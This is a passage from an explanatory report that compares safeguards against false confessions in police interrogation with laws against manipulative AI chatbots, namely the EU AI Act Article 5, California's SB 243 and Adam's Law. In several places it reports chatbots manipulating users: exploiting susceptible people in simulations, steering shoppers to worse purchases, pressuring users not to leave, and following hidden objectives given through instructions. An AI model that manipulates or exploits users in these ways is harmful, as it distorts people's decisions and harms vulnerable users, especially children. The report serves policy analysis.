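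Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers would help if a model had learned to manipulate people in training. They would be less useful if another company had later given the model a hidden objective through its instructions, as the researchers did in Sabour's and Akbulut's experiments.

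### Time limits

Proven false confessions tend to come after interrogations far longer than usual. Kassin and colleagues therefore propose that police departments set a time limit, which officers could exceed only with a supervisor's permission, renewed at regular intervals. Breaks and time in custody before questioning would also count toward the limit. No published study appears to have tested whether a limit reduces false confessions.

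A time limit would probably help most if the suspect knew about it. Madon's experiments suggest that people give up a distant advantage to escape something unpleasant now. A suspect who knows that the questioning must stop at six o'clock can wait for it to end instead of confessing. But a limit on length does not restrict the time of day, so police could still question a suspect who has not slept.

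SB 243 requires chatbot companies to give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. Adam's Law replaces the reminder with default limits of one hour for a single session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. It also turns off push notifications and the use of past conversations in new ones. Only a parent can change these settings.

Adam's Law removes the old rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its time limits don't apply until 1 July. As the text stands, California companies seem to have no legal duty to provide either the reminder or the time limits during those six months, though they may do so voluntarily.

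A time limit should do more than a reminder, because a child can dismiss a reminder and keep chatting. But no published trial appears to have tested whether either makes young people harder to manipulate. A child could also reach a two-hour limit and move to another company's chatbot, or use the two hours at three in the morning.

Limiting session length won't stop a chatbot from pressuring users when they try to leave, which De Freitas and colleagues found can work even after a short chat. Adam's Law addresses this pressure separately, requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks or suggesting that children need to come back often.

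### Bans on lying to suspects

In 2021, Illinois and Oregon became the first US states to prohibit police from lying to minors during interrogations. California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, Minnesota, Nevada and Utah later passed similar laws. England, Germany, Spain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Taiwan and the Nordic countries ban false-evidence ploys for suspects of any age. Kassin and colleagues want the United States to adopt the same ban and its courts to exclude any confession police obtain this way.

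The experiments on false evidence are a good reason for such a ban, but researchers don't know how well existing bans work. No published study appears to have compared false confessions before and after one. That comparison would be hard to make in England, which changed several other police practices at around the same time, and a false confession may take decades to come to light. American states adopted bans at different times, so researchers could compare how often minors confessed, and how often prosecutors later dropped the case, in states with and without a ban.

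A false confession can leave the real culprit free, although some police officers defend lying as a necessary evil that helps to catch dangerous people. Norris and colleagues (2020) studied cases in which DNA cleared an innocent person and identified the perpetrator, and found that most of those perpetrators had gone on to commit more crimes. Catlin's analysis suggests that police who stopped using false evidence and switched to information-gathering would not lose true confessions.

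Even a full ban on lying wouldn't cover an officer who sincerely passes on a mistaken laboratory result, which gives an innocent suspect just as much reason to doubt their memory as a lie would. It also wouldn't cover minimization. Kassin and colleagues suggest that if an officer implies that a crime was accidental, provoked or in self-defence, courts should treat this as an actual promise of leniency. They don't object to an officer telling suspects that they are good people or will feel better after confessing, because the research doesn't show that this alone produces false confessions.

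### Laws against manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest ban on manipulation by AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions are met together:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
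3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the techniques, the changed behaviour and the harm. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a chatbot that promotes self-harm as an example of a banned system.

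The fourth condition, significant harm, rules out many less serious cases. The shopping assistant in Sabour's experiment used manipulative techniques and led people to make worse choices, but buying an overpriced fitness tracker might not count as significant harm. However, the Commission's guidelines include cumulative effects and scale as factors, so small losses to millions of customers might qualify.

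Experiments can't settle which harms are significant. Akbulut and colleagues note that causing participants real harm would be unethical, so they measured smaller effects, such as giving up part of a bonus. Experiments can show that a chatbot changes decisions, but regulators will usually need evidence from actual use to show that the harm was significant.

The law doesn't require intent, so it could cover chatbots like those in Williams's simulations, which learned to exploit susceptible users without anyone telling them to. But the guidelines exempt incidental effects if the company has taken appropriate precautions. They also exempt false information that a model produces by mistake if the company has told users that this can happen. This leaves the same gap as a ban on police lies, since a user who believes an invented record is misled whether or not anyone intended it.

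Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. Loneliness and high suggestibility are not on that list, though the general ban on manipulation can cover people with other vulnerabilities.

Adam's Law instead lists behaviours towards children that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent in their chatbots. The list includes simulating romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging emotional reliance, asking for money to keep the relationship going, and giving praise or flattery out of proportion to the context. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a child changed a decision or came to harm, so the law should be easier to enforce than Article 5 against the behaviour it covers.

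| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | In effect since February 2025; enforceable since August 2025 | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| California, SB 243 | In effect since January 2026 | Injured people can sue |
| California, Adam's Law | Signed; most duties begin in July 2027 | Penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; children who suffer actual harm can also sue |

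Both European bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for violating a newer Article 5 ban, on AI-generated sexual images made without consent, and the same maximum applies to all of Article 5. A year after the first bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the right to sue under SB 243 could be expensive for companies.

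Neither Californian law covers customer-service chatbots, so neither would apply to the earlier example of the customer with an unfamiliar subscription. A single lost refund probably wouldn't count as significant harm under Article 5 either. Older European consumer law may be more useful, because it only requires showing that a commercial practice was likely to influence an average consumer's decision.

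### Lawyers, appropriate adults and parents

Even with a warning or a time limit, the suspect faces the officer alone. Kassin and colleagues therefore recommend that young and vulnerable suspects have a defence lawyer and, where needed, an independent support person present during questioning.

In Britain, an independent adult, called an *appropriate adult*, must accompany suspects under 18 and adults with a mental health condition to protect their rights and welfare. The suspect's lawyer cannot also take this role, because the two do different jobs. A lawyer can advise the suspect not to answer, while an appropriate adult can notice that the suspect hasn't understood the question. Some American states now require minors to consult a lawyer before waiving their rights, or require a lawyer to be present.

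Parents acting as support persons often know too little about interrogation and legal rights to protect their child. Research by Hayley Cleary and colleagues suggests that involving them can put young people at a further disadvantage. For example, a parent who trusts the police might tell a child to cooperate and get it over with, which adds to the pressure to confess.

The case for lawyers and appropriate adults is strong in principle because they reduce isolation and can explain rights that many suspects misunderstand. The evidence comes mainly from wrongful convictions and research on how well people understand those rights. No controlled study appears to have measured how many false confessions lawyers or appropriate adults prevent.

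Chatbot laws rely on parents. Under Adam's Law, a parent can change the time limits, memory and notifications, and can block access completely for a child under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the protective settings stay on, which is a sensible way to protect children whose parents do nothing. But a parent who doesn't understand why memory is off might turn it on for convenience, much as a parent at a police station might encourage a child to talk. The law requires companies to promote the controls and, from 2028, to test whether parents and children can find and use them.

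Parents also have a limited role in an emergency. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, when the threat is credible and imminent, companies can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

Companies must either determine which users are children or apply all these protections to everyone. According to Eichen and Leong, apps will mainly use an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system. California's proposed rules would let websites use face-based age estimates or identity documents, but not users' own statements about their age. Companies that exclude children avoid most of the other duties, so some may do that rather than make their chatbots safer.

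An age limit also leaves out vulnerable adults. The protections in Adam's Law end at 18 unless a company applies them to everyone, while Britain's appropriate adults help people with mental health conditions at any age.

Parental controls also differ from an appropriate adult because a parent can decide how long a child chats but usually isn't there to object when the chatbot applies pressure. Smith's interface came closer to filling that role, because it commented on each reply as the user read it. To be as independent as an appropriate adult, though, it would need to recognise manipulation without using the chatbot's own plans, and the language model that Smith and colleagues tested could not do that reliably.
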